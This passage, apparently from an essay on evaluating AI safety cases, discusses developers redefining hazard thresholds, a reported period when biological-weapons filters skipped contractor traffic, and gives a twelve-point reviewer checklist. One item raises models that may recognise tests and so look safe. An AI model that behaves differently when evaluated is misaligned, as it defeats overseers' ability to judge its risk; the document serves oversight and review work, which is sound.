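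A developer can respond to a hazard by redefining it. The August report changed Anthropic's thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz finds the first change acceptable but worries that the second covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, and leaves out other ways it might help someone develop these weapons. There may be good reasons to revise a threshold, but rewording it does not remove the hazard.

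The other response is to rely on safeguards, which brings the argument much closer to affirmative safety because the developer must then show that the safeguards work and are switched on. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's contractors. No test of the filters themselves could have revealed this, because the fault was in where the company applied them.

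The two sides disagree less than they first seem to. Ruling out known severe hazards was a reasonable standard for models that could do little, but it is no longer enough for the most capable ones. A positive case for safety cannot prove that its list of hazards is complete either. It is more workable to require the developer to state a probability for failures it has not listed, explain how it got that figure, and let someone else choose *L*.

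### A reviewer's checklist

1. **What exactly is the developer claiming?** Write down the version, use, users, period and level of harm. Look for words with narrow definitions, such as "severe", and note what they exclude.
2. **Has a definition or threshold changed since the last decision?** If it has, judge the model by the old one as well.
3. **Where does the argument claim that the list is complete?** If it never does, add the claim yourself and ask for the support.
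4. **What probability does the developer give to unlisted failures?** If there is no figure, choose one and see whether the decision survives doubling it.
5. **Does "ruled out" mean absent, not found, or fixed?** For "not found", ask how often the same test caught a system known to have the failure, and how hard the testers tried.
6. **Would an unsafe model have produced the same result?** Pay particular attention to favourable user trials and to tests that the model may have recognised.
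7. **Which claims would fail together?** Find the premise that most of the others need, assume it is false, and estimate the risk again.
8. **Which eliminations depend on safeguards?** Ask for evidence that those safeguards run on all traffic, including traffic from staff and contractors.
9. **Did anyone involved feel uneasy without being able to point to a number?** Speak to them directly.
10. **Which result would have stopped the release?** Give more weight to an answer that the developer wrote down before testing.
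11. **Are the remaining odds below 1/*L*?** Calculate the largest *L* at which release is still right, and ask whether the people who would bear the harm would accept it.
12. **Could a smaller release do less harm if the argument is wrong?** Check that the developer can withdraw the model, and name the person who will decide to do so.
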